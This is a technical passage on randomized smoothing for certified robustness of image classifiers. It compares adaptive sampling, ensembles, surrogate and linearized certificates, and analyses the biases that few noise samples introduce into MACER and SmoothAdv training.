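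The bets do not depend on p, so the same votes give the wealth for every candidate, and the candidates not yet ruled out always form an interval. If 0.841 is ruled out and lies below the vote share, every smaller candidate is ruled out too, so we do not need a separate game for each one.

Voráček compared both constructions with the staged method on CIFAR-10, using σ = 1 and α = 0.001, and repeated the experiment after retraining the network. The table gives the average number of samples needed to decide about one image.

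| Network | r | Staged | Growing sample | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| Original | 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| Original | 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
| Retrained | 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| Retrained | 1.25 | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
| Retrained | 2 | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

In the "growing sample" column, the method tests each time the sample grows by 10%, rather than each time it doubles. Betting needed 40–73% fewer samples than the staged method on the original network, but only 17–47% fewer on the retrained one. At r = 0.5, retraining alone quadrupled the average number of samples betting needed. A few images near the threshold can dominate such averages, so the exact savings are a poor guide to the savings on another network. All the averages are still far below 100,000 samples.

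Voráček attributes part of the advantage to the staged method's even division of α, which he says hurts small samples. This seems unlikely with four stages, because his doubling schedule leaves only α/56 for the test at 128 samples, much less than the α/4 each stage gets. His schedule's finer steps probably matter more. An input with p_A = 0.86 needs about 5,100 samples at r = σ under Wald's ideal test. The staged method has no test between 1,000 and 10,000 samples, and it discards the votes from earlier stages, so it will usually draw 11,100 samples.

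Adaptive sampling also complicates the use of a graphics processor, which classifies many copies at once. When images finish at different times, part of each batch goes unused. Voráček avoids this by filling each batch of 100 with copies of several undecided images. At r = 0.5 on the original network, the betting method took 0.05 seconds per image and the staged method took 0.13.

### When adaptive sampling saves little

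Published results usually plot certified accuracy as a curve over all radii. Stopping early doesn't help when estimating this curve, because every input has some radius on the curve that nearly equals its own exact radius, and deciding which side the input falls on takes as many samples as the budget allows. The same holds for the average certified radius, unless the user accepts a loss in radius, as Chen and colleagues do.

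A confidence sequence can even make the curve worse. After 100,000 unanimous votes, the betting method certifies a radius of 3.65σ, while an ordinary bound certifies 3.81σ. The betting method's radius is smaller because its bound allows for early stopping, even when the user doesn't stop early. If only a few radii matter, however, one confidence sequence can be used to test all of them without dividing α again, because its intervals all hold simultaneously.

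Voráček also measured how many samples it takes to estimate p_A to a fixed precision. To get an interval narrower than 0.01, his two methods needed nearly 200,000 samples per image on average, and the staged method needed 769,000. Testing r = 0.5 on the same kind of network took about 500. Stopping a confidence sequence when its interval is narrow enough would also give Chen and colleagues' approach a rigorous limit on the loss, but Voráček's results show that such precision can require many samples.

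Large radii also limit how much adaptive sampling can save. Certifying a radius of 3σ takes at least 5,100 unanimous votes with an ordinary bound, and about 8,900 with a betting-based one. At such radii, adaptive sampling can save time on inputs that fail certification, but not much on those that pass.

### Use in work from 2025 and 2026

Fixed sample sizes remain the norm. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) observe that certification comes down to a yes-or-no decision at a preset radius, yet their smoothing baseline on ImageNet draws 2,000 noisy copies of every image, 50 to pick the class and 1,950 to certify it. With their settings of r = 0.14, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the betting method could certify an image after 10 unanimous votes. They instead replace the certificate with a substitute that takes less compute, and accept a guarantee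 that limits false approvals only on average over inputs.

Sun and colleagues use 5,000 samples for every pair of images they certify. Seven of their eight defended image-matching models have a mean certified radius of 0.2993, the largest that 5,000 samples can certify at σ = 0.10. They report that every pair is certified at radius 0.2. Betting could have certified this smaller radius with about 460 unanimous votes per pair.

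Liang uses confidence sequences based on betting to tighten the bound for soft votes at a given sample size, rather than to stop sampling early. Lin and colleagues speed up certification with an analytic approximation instead of adaptive sampling.

Park and colleagues come closest to adopting these methods, but only as baselines for their own. On CIFAR-10, with a maximum of 10,000 samples, the first baseline used 5,883 per input and the second used 7,281. Park and colleagues attribute the first to Seferis and colleagues, but its pilot sample and limit on the relative loss match the method of Chen and colleagues. The second, inspired by Voráček, checks after every 1,000 samples whether more would noticeably enlarge the radius. It then computes an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound, as if the sample size had been fixed in advance, so it lacks the guarantee of a confidence sequence. Adding up the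 failure probabilities of the ten possible stopping points gives no useful limit either, because the main comparison uses α = 0.25 and the sum is 2.5.

Both baselines are also designed to estimate the radius closely, which explains their modest savings. But the main accuracy figure Park and colleagues report is certified accuracy at radius zero, which does not require a close estimate. At α = 0.25, a betting test could certify an input at radius zero after four unanimous votes for a class picked beforehand.

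## Reducing the noise or replacing the sampling

Adaptive sampling changes how many noisy copies the network classifies without changing the network or its p_A. An ensemble makes the votes more consistent. Learned predictors and analytic approximations estimate p_A from the clean image, with little or no sampling of the network. These estimates also have errors, and a certificate is valid only if its bound accounts for them.

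### Ensembles

Horváth and colleagues run k networks on each noisy copy, average their raw class scores, and count one vote for the class with the highest average. The networks share an architecture and training method and differ only in random seed. The ensemble is a single base classifier, so the radius theorem and the Clopper–Pearson bound apply to it unchanged.

The argument for ensembles concerns the margin, which is the score of class A minus the score of a rival. A copy votes for A when A's margin over every rival is positive. Let s² be the variance of one network's margin across noisy copies, and let ζ be the correlation between the margins of two networks. The averaged margin then has variance

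s² · (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k.

The variance falls as 1/k when ζ = 0, levels off at ζs² when ζ is between 0 and 1, and doesn't fall at all when ζ = 1.

If there are two classes and the margin is normally distributed with mean m, then p_A = Φ(m/s) and the exact radius is σm/s, which grows as s shrinks. If ζ = 0.5, three networks enlarge the exact radius by 22% and ten by 35%. The increase never exceeds 41%, however many networks are averaged. Horváth and colleagues likewise found that three to five networks gave most of the improvement. On some images, most of the networks favor a wrong class, and the ensemble then votes for it more consistently than a single network would.

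To compare ensembles with larger samples, they fitted this model to 50 small CIFAR-10 networks and one image. With 1,000 noisy copies, going from one network to 50 raised the expected certified radius by 191%. Giving a single network 50 times as many copies raised it by only 28%. These percentages fit a p_A of about 0.70 for the single network and 0.907 for the ensemble:

| | Exact radius | Certified radius | Shortfall |
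|---|---|---|---|
| 1 network, 1,000 copies | 0.52σ | 0.39σ | 0.13σ |
| 1 network, 50,000 copies | 0.52σ | 0.51σ | 0.02σ |
| 50 networks, 1,000 copies | 1.32σ | 1.15σ | 0.17σ |

Extra copies can recover at most the shortfall of 0.13σ. The ensemble raises the exact radius by 0.80σ, but its shortfall is slightly larger than the single network's. Although its vote share has a smaller standard error (0.009 instead of 0.014), Φ⁻¹ is steeper at the higher probability. So an ensemble does not reduce the estimation error in the radius.

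When p_A is close to one, drawing more samples is a better use of the same computation than adding networks. If p_A is 0.9999, a single network with 10,000 noise samples certifies about 3.11σ, while an ensemble of ten networks with 1,000 samples cannot certify more than 2.46σ. Horváth and colleagues saw this effect on CIFAR-10 when they compared the two with equal numbers of forward passes. The ensemble did better at most radii, and the single network did better only at radii above the largest the ensemble could certify.

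With 100,000 copies in every case, they measured these average certified radii:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 1 network | CIFAR-10, 10 networks | ImageNet, 1 network | ImageNet, 3 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.535 | 0.648 | 0.875 | 0.968 |
| Noise, with a penalty for inconsistent outputs | 0.708 | 0.756 | 1.022 | 1.108 |
| Noise, with adversarial attacks | 0.707 | 0.730 | 1.011 | 1.065 |

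The noise level was σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 1 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble gained 21% with plain noise training but only 3–7% with the other two methods. The smaller gains fit the variance argument, since those two methods already make a single network's votes more consistent.

### Predicting the vote shares

Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image. They train it on the shares they get by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of every CIFAR-10 training image. To certify a new image, they pick the class by ordinary voting with 100 noisy copies. If the surrogate's top class is the same, they multiply that class's predicted share by 100,000 and put the result into the Clopper–Pearson formula as if it were a count of votes.

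The formula allows for the random error of 100,000 votes, but none were drawn for this image. It does not allow for the surrogate's prediction error, which is the error that matters. If p_A is 0.9 and the surrogate predicts 0.95, the formula treats the prediction as 95,000 votes out of 100,000 and gives a lower bound of 0.948 and a radius of 1.62σ, although the exact radius is 1.28σ.

Across three surrogate sizes and two noise levels, the predicted radius was too large on 19–23% of test images and too small on 27–36%, counting only images whose predicted and sampled radii were both above 0.25. The overestimates exceeded the sampled radius by an average of 27–37%.

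An overestimate makes the certificate invalid because robustness beyond the exact radius cannot be proved from p_A alone. Underestimates on other images don't compensate, and a user cannot tell which certificates are too large. Repeating the calculation doesn't help, since the surrogate makes the same prediction every time.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compare their predictions with the certified radius from 100,000 samples, which is slightly below the exact radius. They point out that a prediction above this sampled radius need not exceed the exact one. At σ = 0.25, however, most of the overestimates probably do. The overestimated images had an average sampled radius of about 0.53, where the sampled radius is only about 0.008 below the exact one, and the average overestimate was 0.12–0.14.

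The errors partly cancel, so they barely show in the summary results. At σ = 0.5, the smallest surrogate had an average certified radius of 0.494, compared with 0.524 for sampling. At radius 0.75, its apparent certified accuracy was slightly higher than that of sampling, at 33.0% against 32.4%. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that no mathematical framework supports the method's estimates.

### Conformal calibration

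Park and colleagues add the missing allowance for the surrogate's error. Their method, RRISE, starts from a copy of the base classifier and retrains only its last layer on stored vote shares. The training loss is linear in these shares, so their random errors average out over the training set. Conformal calibration, a general technique for putting error bounds on predictions, then measures how far the surrogate overestimates:

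1. Set aside M images that played no part in training the surrogate and come from the same distribution as the future inputs.
2. Run the surrogate once on each image and record its top class and the predicted probability q of that class.
3. Classify n noisy copies of each image with the base classifier and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, with failure probability β, on the true probability of the surrogate's class.
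4. Subtract this bound from q. A positive difference means that the surrogate's prediction was higher than the bound.
5. Sort the M differences and let δ be the one in position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up. If it is negative, use zero.
6. For every later input, run the surrogate once and certify the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − δ), provided that q − δ is above one half.

In the main experiments, M was about 1,000 and γ was 0.249, so δ was the 752nd smallest difference. If a new image comes from the same distribution, its difference is equally likely to have any rank among the M + 1 differences, so it exceeds δ with probability at most γ. The Clopper–Pearson bound fails with probability at most β, so q − δ is a valid lower bound on p_A with probability at least 1 − β − γ.

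This probability is an average over the random choice of calibration images, their noise and the new image. The standard procedure gives a stronger guarantee that, for every input, at most a fraction α of repeated runs produce a false certificate. In RRISE, once δ is fixed, the bound for a given image is either right in every run or wrong in every run. Images of one rare type could all get false certificates as long as enough other images get valid ones.

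The main experiments allow a total failure probability of 0.25, so if only 40% of inputs were certified, more than half of the certificates could be false. The usual rate of 0.001 is practically unattainable with 1,000 calibration images. Splitting it equally between β and γ would require at least 1,999 images, and δ would then be the largest difference among them.

Lower failure rates also make δ much larger. Since q is at most one, no certified radius can exceed σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ). The table shows this limit and the certified accuracy at radius zero for two failure rates.

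| Dataset | Largest radius, 25% failures | Largest radius, 1% failures | Reported accuracy, both rates | Implied accuracy, 1% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | over 2.5σ | 0.58σ | 87.4% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.05σ | 0.25σ | 70.3% | 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.99σ | none | 33.9% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.28σ | none | 27.4% | 0% |

With 10,000 noisy copies, the standard procedure can certify up to 3.31σ at a 1% failure rate.

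The reported accuracies do not change with δ, which conflicts with the paper's definition of certified accuracy. On CIFAR-100, δ is 0.76 at the 1% rate, so q − δ is at most 0.24 and no image can be certified. The reported figures are probably the surrogate's ordinary accuracy. For CIFAR-10 at the 1% rate, the correct figure can be calculated from other results in the paper. The lower bound was between 0.5 and 0.75 for 65.3% of images, which include every certified image, and 84.1% of these were classified correctly, so certified accuracy is 55%. The headline result, that RRISE comes within 0.84 percentage points of standard smoothing, is therefore weak evidence about its certificates.

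The surrogate's starting point strongly affects δ. When Park and colleagues calibrated a surrogate trained with the loss from *Accelerated Smoothing*, δ on CIFAR-100 was 0.98 for a randomly initialized network and 0.42 for one that started from the base classifier. RRISE did better when they retrained every layer instead of only the last, which lowered δ on CIFAR-100 from 0.16 to nearly zero at the 25% failure rate.

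Park and colleagues note that the guarantee requires future inputs to resemble the calibration images, so a change in the data may call for recalibration. Deliberate attacks are also a problem, because the surrogate is deployed in place of the smoothed classifier g. When the bound holds and the radius is positive, g returns the surrogate's class everywhere within that radius, but nothing proves that the surrogate's own prediction is stable there. An attacker can look for a small change that makes the surrogate misclassify an image. The altered image is not a random draw from the calibration distribution, so calibration doesn't cover the surrogate's prediction or radius for it.

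### Linearizing the network

In Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, Lin and colleagues replace the noisy forward passes with a formula. All layers but the last turn the image into a list of features, and they approximate this mapping near the clean image with a linear function. Gaussian noise in the image then becomes roughly Gaussian noise in the class scores, with a mean and covariance that they can compute directly. The covariance also includes uncertainty about the weights of the last layer, which they estimate from the training data.

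The next step converts the Gaussian over class scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. If μ_j is the mean score of class j, v_j its variance and K the number of classes, the Dirichlet parameter for class j is

(1/v_j) · (1 − 2/K + (e^{μ_j}/K²) · Σ_l e^{−μ_l}).

This formula ignores correlations between the scores. Lin and colleagues then draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the top class has the largest probability. They put this count into the Clopper–Pearson formula and the resulting bound into the usual radius formula. Drawing the lists takes little compute because it doesn't involve the network.

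The bound covers only the random error of the Dirichlet draws. For it to be a valid lower bound on p_A, the share of Dirichlet draws won by the top class would have to be no larger than its share of the network's votes. That requires several approximations to be accurate, or to err on the safe side:

- The features must be close to linear over the whole range of the noise. Lin and colleagues derive the linear approximation for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise typically moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 28.
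- The class scores must be close to Gaussian, and the added uncertainty about the weights must not raise the top class's share. The network that casts the votes has fixed weights.
- The Dirichlet distribution must match the probabilities that the Gaussian scores produce.

Lin and colleagues prove a result only for the last of these. Their theorem bounds the distance between the two distributions when the covariance of the scores is small and both densities are smooth. This bound on the distance contains an unspecified constant, so it cannot be subtracted from the lower bound as a safety margin. The proof also requires a Dirichlet distribution that matches both a given mean and a given covariance matrix, but its K parameters are generally too few to match both.

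The linear step alone is enough to invalidate the guarantee. With two classes and fixed weights, a linearized margin m with gradient ∇m has a standard deviation of σ‖∇m‖. The radius formula then gives m/‖∇m‖, the distance to the linear approximation's decision boundary, but the real network's boundary may curve much closer to the image.

The experiments point to a large error. Lin and colleagues compare their method with ordinary sampling on networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5:

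| | CIFAR-10, radius 0 | CIFAR-10, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 0 | ImageNet, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 85.4% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 46.5% |

The paper presents the difference as an improvement in certified accuracy. But ordinary sampling measures the network's votes directly, and with 100,000 noisy copies its error in p_A is at most about half a percentage point. A radius of 1 requires p_A to be at least 97.7%, and sampling could not verify that the correct class reached that level for any CIFAR-10 image. If both rows describe the same smoothed classifier, the theorem supports practically none of the certificates that the new method issues at this radius. The approximation probably describes how the network behaves very close to the clean image, where a network trained without noise is accurate.

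### Costs and break-even points

The table compares the resources each method uses on CIFAR-10 with those used by standard smoothing. Horváth and colleagues sample 100,000 noisy copies of each input.

| Work | One-off cost | Cost per input | Standard cost per input | Inputs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horváth and colleagues | training nine more networks | 1,000,000 forward passes | 100,000 forward passes | never |
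| Bhardwaj and colleagues | 180–190 hours of sampling, plus 15–70 minutes of training | 18–25 ms | 11.5 s | 57,000–60,000 |
| Park and colleagues | 500 million forward passes, plus training | 1 forward pass | 10,000 forward passes | about 50,000 |
| Lin and colleagues | estimating the uncertainty of the last layer | 0.7 s | 9.8 s | unknown |

An ensemble needs extra computation for every input but gives a larger certified radius. Horváth and colleagues reduce this computation by querying the networks in order of accuracy and stopping when the first few agree. This rule defines another valid base classifier, so the guarantee still holds. With ten networks at σ = 0.25, stopping when the first five agreed made certification 1.6 times faster without lowering the average certified radius. Stopping when the first two agreed made it 3.3 times faster and kept 81% of the ensemble's gain. For a preset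 radius of 0.25, combining early agreement with staged certification cut the ensemble's certification time 67-fold, so ten networks can take less time than one network does under the standard procedure.

The two surrogates break even at around 50,000 inputs because each needs vote shares for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which takes as much sampling as certifying 50,000 inputs. Park and colleagues count each training batch of 512 images as one forward pass and leave out calibration. Counting both training and calibration in full raises their break-even point from about 50,000 to 53,000.

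The training targets may not need 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The reported CIFAR-10 accuracy was 70.4% with 500 copies per image and 70.3% with 10,000. Using 500 would reduce the sampling to 25 million forward passes, although the accuracy is probably a poor guide to how δ would change.

Lin and colleagues do not report how long their one-off step takes. If it took an hour, the method would break even after about 400 CIFAR-10 images. The time saved per image is larger on small devices. On a Raspberry Pi 4, certification with a compact network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691, a 494-fold speedup. These comparisons, like those for *Accelerated Smoothing*, are between a valid certificate and one that lacks a guarantee.

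A surrogate takes longer to break even against adaptive sampling. Park and colleagues report that RRISE breaks even after 211,000 and 181,000 CIFAR-10 inputs against their two adaptive baselines. Those figures are for looser versions of the baselines, which draw about 2,400 and 2,800 noisy copies per input. The versions in the main comparison draw more than twice as many, which lowers the break-even points to about 85,000 and 69,000. For a single preset radius, Voráček's betting method needed as few as 531 samples per image on one CIFAR-10 network. Against a method using that many samples per input, RRISE would have to certify about 940,000 inputs to break even. The betting method's guarantee also holds for each input separately.

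## How few samples distort the training loss and its gradient

Prediction and certification keep the network's weights fixed, while training uses the noisy copies to update them. Each update follows the gradient of a loss, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each weight. With only 1 to 16 copies per image, sampling adds variance and bias to both the loss and its gradient.

### Why training cannot reuse certification

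A count of hard votes changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Zhai and colleagues point out that the true probability p_A varies smoothly with the weights, and that the problem comes from estimating it by counting. Using more noisy copies of the input makes the jumps smaller, but the gradient between them is still zero.

The confidence bound is another obstacle. With α = 0.001, no radius can be certified from fewer than ten noisy copies. With 16, a unanimous vote gives a certified radius of 0.38σ, one dissenting vote lowers it to 0.13σ, and two or more lead to abstention. A loss built on this bound would have the same value for an image with 14 correct votes as for one with none.

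*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* uses a confidence bound in training only to decide how often each image appears. Every ten epochs (passes through the training set), the method counts the correct votes among 16 noisy copies of each image and computes the bound with a looser α of 0.1. It divides the resulting radius by 0.67σ, the exact radius at p_A = 0.75, and uses the ratio as the image's sampling weight, with a minimum of 1. This signal is still coarse, since the formula gives a weight of 1.64 to an image with 16 correct votes, 1.13 to one with 15, and 1 to all others.

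### One training step of MACER

MACER, the method of Zhai and colleagues, maximizes an estimate of the radius directly. At each step it takes a minibatch, a small group of training images, and does the following for each image:

1. Run the network on k noisy copies.
2. Average the soft scores of each class over the copies. Let s̄ be the average for the correct class.
3. Add −log s̄ to the loss. This is the cross-entropy term, which rewards accuracy.
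4. If some other class has a higher average than the correct one, skip the remaining steps for this image.
5. Take the wrong class with the highest average, r̄, as the runner-up, and estimate the radius as R̂ = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s̄) − Φ⁻¹(r̄)).
6. Add λ · max(γσ/2 − R̂, 0) to the loss.

The algorithm then averages the loss over the minibatch and updates the weights. Step 4 is the correctness filter. The hinge term in step 6 penalizes any radius below the target γσ/2 and is zero for larger ones. Zhai and colleagues use γ = 8, so the target is 4σ, slightly above the ceiling for 100,000 samples. The constant λ sets the weight of the radius term. On CIFAR-10, it is 12 for σ = 0.25 and 4 for σ = 0.5. For σ = 1, they leave the radius term out at first and add it with λ = 12 after lowering the learning rate.

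The radius term multiplies the network's raw outputs by β = 16 before the softmax, which brings soft votes close to hard ones. Zhai and colleagues report that training stays stable if the large β applies to this term but not to the cross-entropy.

The paper explains why its loss needs soft votes and a hinge, but it does not analyze the errors caused by a small k. The formulas and worked examples below for those errors follow from the definition of the loss and do not come from the paper.

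### A worked example with two copies

Suppose there are two classes and k = 2, and the correct class scores 0.9 on one copy and 0.3 on the other. We can pool the copies by averaging their scores before applying the logarithm or Φ⁻¹, as MACER does, or we can apply the function to each score separately and average the results.

| | Pooled | Averaged singly |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.51 | 0.65 |
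| Radius | 0.25σ | 0.38σ |

If we treat each copy separately and also apply the correctness filter to it, the filter removes the second copy, leaving only the first copy's radius of 1.28σ.

To see which numbers are right, suppose that half of all possible noisy copies score 0.9 and the other half score 0.3. The true mean score is then 0.6, the exact log loss is 0.51 and the exact soft-vote radius is 0.25σ. The pooled values above are correct because the two copies happen to represent the noise perfectly. But half of all pairs contain two high scores or two low ones. The table averages over every possible draw:

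| k | Log loss | Radius, no filter | Draws that pass the filter | Radius in those draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.655 | 0.38σ | 50% | 1.28σ |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.32σ | 75% | 0.60σ |
| 4 | 0.545 | 0.28σ | 69% | 0.50σ |
| 16 | 0.519 | 0.26σ | 89% | 0.30σ |
| Exact | 0.511 | 0.25σ | 100% | 0.25σ |

All three averages are too high when k is small. The filter causes the largest error.

### The bias of the log loss

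The average score s̄ is an unbiased estimate of the true mean score m, but −log s̄ is not an unbiased estimate of −log m. The curve of −log is steeper at low scores, so an average that is too low raises the loss more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. A Taylor expansion gives

−log s̄ ≈ −log m − (s̄ − m)/m + (s̄ − m)²/(2m²).

The middle term averages zero. If one copy's score has variance V, the last term averages

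bias ≈ V/(2km²).

In the example, V = 0.09 and m = 0.6, so the formula gives 0.0625 for k = 2 and 0.0078 for k = 16. The exact biases are 0.072 and 0.008.

A bias that stayed the same for all weights would not affect training, but this one changes with them. The gradient of −log s̄ is the average gradient of the scores divided by s̄, with a minus sign. The numerator and the denominator are each unbiased, but their ratio is not. Averaged over the noise, it equals the gradient of the average k-copy loss, so training with k copies actually minimizes about

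−log m + V/(2km²).

The second term penalizes the variance of the scores relative to their mean, and this penalty shrinks as k grows. Training with few copies therefore pushes the network toward similar scores across noisy copies, as well as a high average score. This may even help, because the hard-vote radius is larger when more copies get the same class.

Plain noise training with several copies does not have this bias. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* defines the loss by computing the cross-entropy on each of the k noisy copies separately and then averaging. For every k, this is an unbiased estimate of the training objective, the expected loss on a single copy, so extra copies only reduce the variance. MACER with the radius term switched off is the same method for k = 1, but not for k = 16.

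The pooled loss also puts less emphasis than the singly averaged loss on the copies with the lowest scores. The singly averaged loss pushes up the correct class's raw output on each copy in proportion to 1 − s, where s is the copy's score. In the example, it pushes seven times as hard on the copy with 0.3 as on the one with 0.9. The pooled loss pushes in proportion to s(1 − s), so the ratio is only 2.3.

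### Errors in the radius term

The curvature of Φ⁻¹ biases the radius upward when the mean score is above one half, as it does for the raw estimate. In the example, the bias is 0.06σ at k = 2 and 0.005σ at k = 16. The hinge penalizes small radii, so overestimating the radius makes the hinge term of the loss too small, while the cross-entropy term is too large.

The correctness filter adds a selection effect, because an image passes when its copies happen to score well and MACER then estimates the radius from the same copies. At k = 2, the pair with two low scores fails the filter, and the remaining draws have an average radius of 0.60σ, more than twice the exact value. CERTIFY avoids this by choosing the class from a separate batch. If training used one copy for the filter and the other for the radius, the average in the example would be 0.38σ, but the curvature bias would be larger because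 the radius would be estimated from only one copy.

The filter can also let in images that it should exclude. If an image scores 0.7 and 0.1 equally often, its mean score is 0.4 and the soft smoothed classifier misclassifies it. In a quarter of sample pairs, however, both scores are 0.7, and MACER counts the image as correctly classified with a radius of 0.52σ.

The radius term raises the correct class's score relative to the runner-up's for every image that passes the filter, so neither of the filter's mistakes pushes that score in the wrong direction. But the radius term does not act on an image near the decision boundary in exactly those draws where the image looks worst, which leaves only the cross-entropy term.

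The runner-up class is also chosen using the same copies. As in the raw estimate, this makes the radius too small and partly offsets the other errors. The choice also determines which class the gradient pushes down. With k = 2, one badly classified copy can decide the runner-up, and another class may replace it the next time the image appears. Over many updates these pushes spread across the competing classes, but any single push is a poor guide to which class is the strongest competitor.

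### The slope of Φ⁻¹ and the hinge

The slope of Φ⁻¹ is 5.7 at a score of 0.9, 37 at 0.99 and about 2,500 at 0.9999. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* finds that the slope of the certified radius passes 1,000σ as p_A approaches one, even with the ceiling set by 100,000 samples. Zhai and colleagues say that this steep slope would make the gradient explode if they maximized the radius directly, so they use the hinge loss to prevent it. The gradient of the hinge loss is zero once the estimated radius exceeds the target.

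Zhai and colleagues prove that the slope is bounded when the estimated radius is below the target, but they do not give a number. We can calculate one for the correct class. The runner-up's score is at most 1 − s̄, so the estimated radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(s̄), and the hinge is active only if Φ⁻¹(s̄) is below γ/2. With γ = 8, the slope of Φ⁻¹ at s̄ is therefore at most 1/φ(4), or about 7,500, when the hinge is active.

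This bound is still very large, but the softmax offsets much of it because a score close to one hardly changes when the raw outputs change. With two classes and a mean score above one half, the combined gradient of Φ⁻¹(s̄) with respect to the raw margins of all copies stays below about 1.25β, or 20 for β = 16. So with exact arithmetic, the gradient would not explode when backpropagated through the softmax.

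Rounding is a more serious problem. If the correct class has an ordinary score of 0.75, its odds against the other class are 3 to 1. Sharpening with β = 16 raises the odds to 3¹⁶, or 43 million to 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the resulting score to exactly one. If this happens on every copy, the slope of Φ⁻¹ is infinite and the slope of the softmax is zero, so their product is undefined. The hinge assigns such an image a gradient of zero, but the code must exclude the image before differentiating, because multiplying the hinge's zero by the infinite slope is also undefined.

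The drawback of the hinge is that it removes the gradient for images whose radius is overestimated. With two classes, sharpened scores and γ = 8, the radius term has no gradient whenever the correct class gets at least two-thirds of the score on every copy. Suppose the correct class reaches two-thirds on 90% of an image's noisy copies and the network misclassifies the rest. The image's exact hard-vote radius is 1.28σ, far below the 4σ target. But with k = 2, both copies reach two-thirds in 81% of draws, and the radius term then has no gradient for the image. With k = 16, all the copies reach it in 18.5% of draws.

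Sharpening also limits which noisy copies can contribute to the gradient when the hinge is active. A copy whose ordinary score is below 0.4 or above 0.6 contributes less than 1% as much as a copy with a score of 0.5. If 5% of an image's noisy copies score between 0.4 and 0.6, a draw of two includes at least one of them 10% of the time, and a draw of 16 does 56% of the time. In the earlier example, sharpening turns the scores of 0.9 and 0.3 into almost exactly 1 and 0. Their average is then about one half, so the radius is about zero, and neither copy contributes more than a tiny amount to the gradient.

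### What a minibatch can average out

Averaging the loss over a minibatch reduces the scatter but not the bias, just as averaging radii over a test set does.

Suppose a minibatch contains 256 images like the one in the example, with two copies each. The log loss of a single image has a standard deviation of 0.40. Averaging over the minibatch reduces this to 0.025, while the bias is still 0.072. The next table compares three ways to spend 512 forward passes:

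| Images | Copies per image | Scatter of the average loss | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.144 |
| 256 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.072 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.023 | 0.008 |

The scatter caused by the noise depends almost entirely on the total number of noisy copies, but the bias depends on the number per image. Training images also differ from one another, which adds scatter that more copies per image cannot reduce. This added scatter is larger with a minibatch of 32 images than with one of 512.

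A small learning rate lets the random errors of many updates cancel, but the weights still move toward the minimum of the biased loss. Errors from the filter and the hinge don't cancel either, because an image always loses its radius gradient in the draws where its copies look best or worst.

### Attacks steered by a noisy gradient

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, apply adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. Their method, SmoothAdv, uses the noisy copies to design an attack as well as to train on the result. For each training image, it works as follows:

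1. Draw k noise vectors.
2. Search for a perturbation of length at most ε that makes −log s̄ as large as possible. Take T steps, each along the gradient computed from the k noisy copies.
3. Add the perturbation and the same k noise vectors to the image, and update the weights with the ordinary cross-entropy of the resulting copies.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used k = 1, 2, 4 and 8 noisy copies of each input, with 2 to 10 attack steps. The ImageNet experiments used one copy and one or two steps.

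Salman and colleagues stress that the attack must average the scores over the noise samples before taking the logarithm. The attack then lowers the average score, which the soft smoothed classifier uses to decide. If the attack instead averages the logarithms of the individual scores, it searches for an image that fools the base classifier f under noise. Salman and colleagues note that attacks of this kind had not worked well for Cohen and colleagues.

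With k = 1, however, there is nothing to pool, so the two objectives have the same gradient. Suppose the attack must choose between two perturbed images. Every noisy copy of the first scores 0.55, while half the copies of the second score 0.9 and half score 0.3, for a mean of 0.6. The first is the better attack because its mean is lower, and its exact log loss is 0.60 compared with 0.51 for the second. But the average one-copy loss is 0.60 for the first and 0.65 for the second, so an attack that maximizes the one-copy loss would, on average, choose the worse image. With two copies, the second image's average loss drops to 0.58, which restores the correct order.

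Salman and colleagues state that their gradient estimate is biased but do not say by how much. The derivation for the log loss still applies, with the gradient now taken with respect to the image. For a given perturbation and fresh noise, the attack on average follows the gradient of −log m + V/(2km²). With few copies, it therefore moves toward images whose scores vary widely as well as images with a low mean score. The variance term, which is a penalty in weight training, becomes a reward here because the attack maximizes the loss.

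Salman and colleagues also reuse the noise vectors in every attack step, and again when they update the weights. They explain that this helps to stabilize the attack. It also lets the attack exploit those particular vectors. Write J(x′) for the exact loss at a perturbed image x′ and Ĵ(x′) for its estimate from k copies. If the search were perfect, then

E[max Ĵ(x′)] ≥ max E[Ĵ(x′)] ≥ max J(x′).

The first inequality comes from choosing the maximum of noisy estimates, and the second from the bias of the logarithm. So the attack looks stronger than it is. On fresh noise, the perturbation it finds does at most as much damage as the best possible one, and usually less. This gap doesn't show up in the weight update, which reuses the attack's noise. With k = 1, the procedure amounts to an ordinary attack on f at a single noisy image.

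Measurements of the attack are consistent with this explanation. Salman et al. ran 20-step attacks on Cohen et al.'s CIFAR-10 models. With one noisy copy, their attack was weaker than a standard attack on the base classifier. It grew stronger with more copies, up to about 128.

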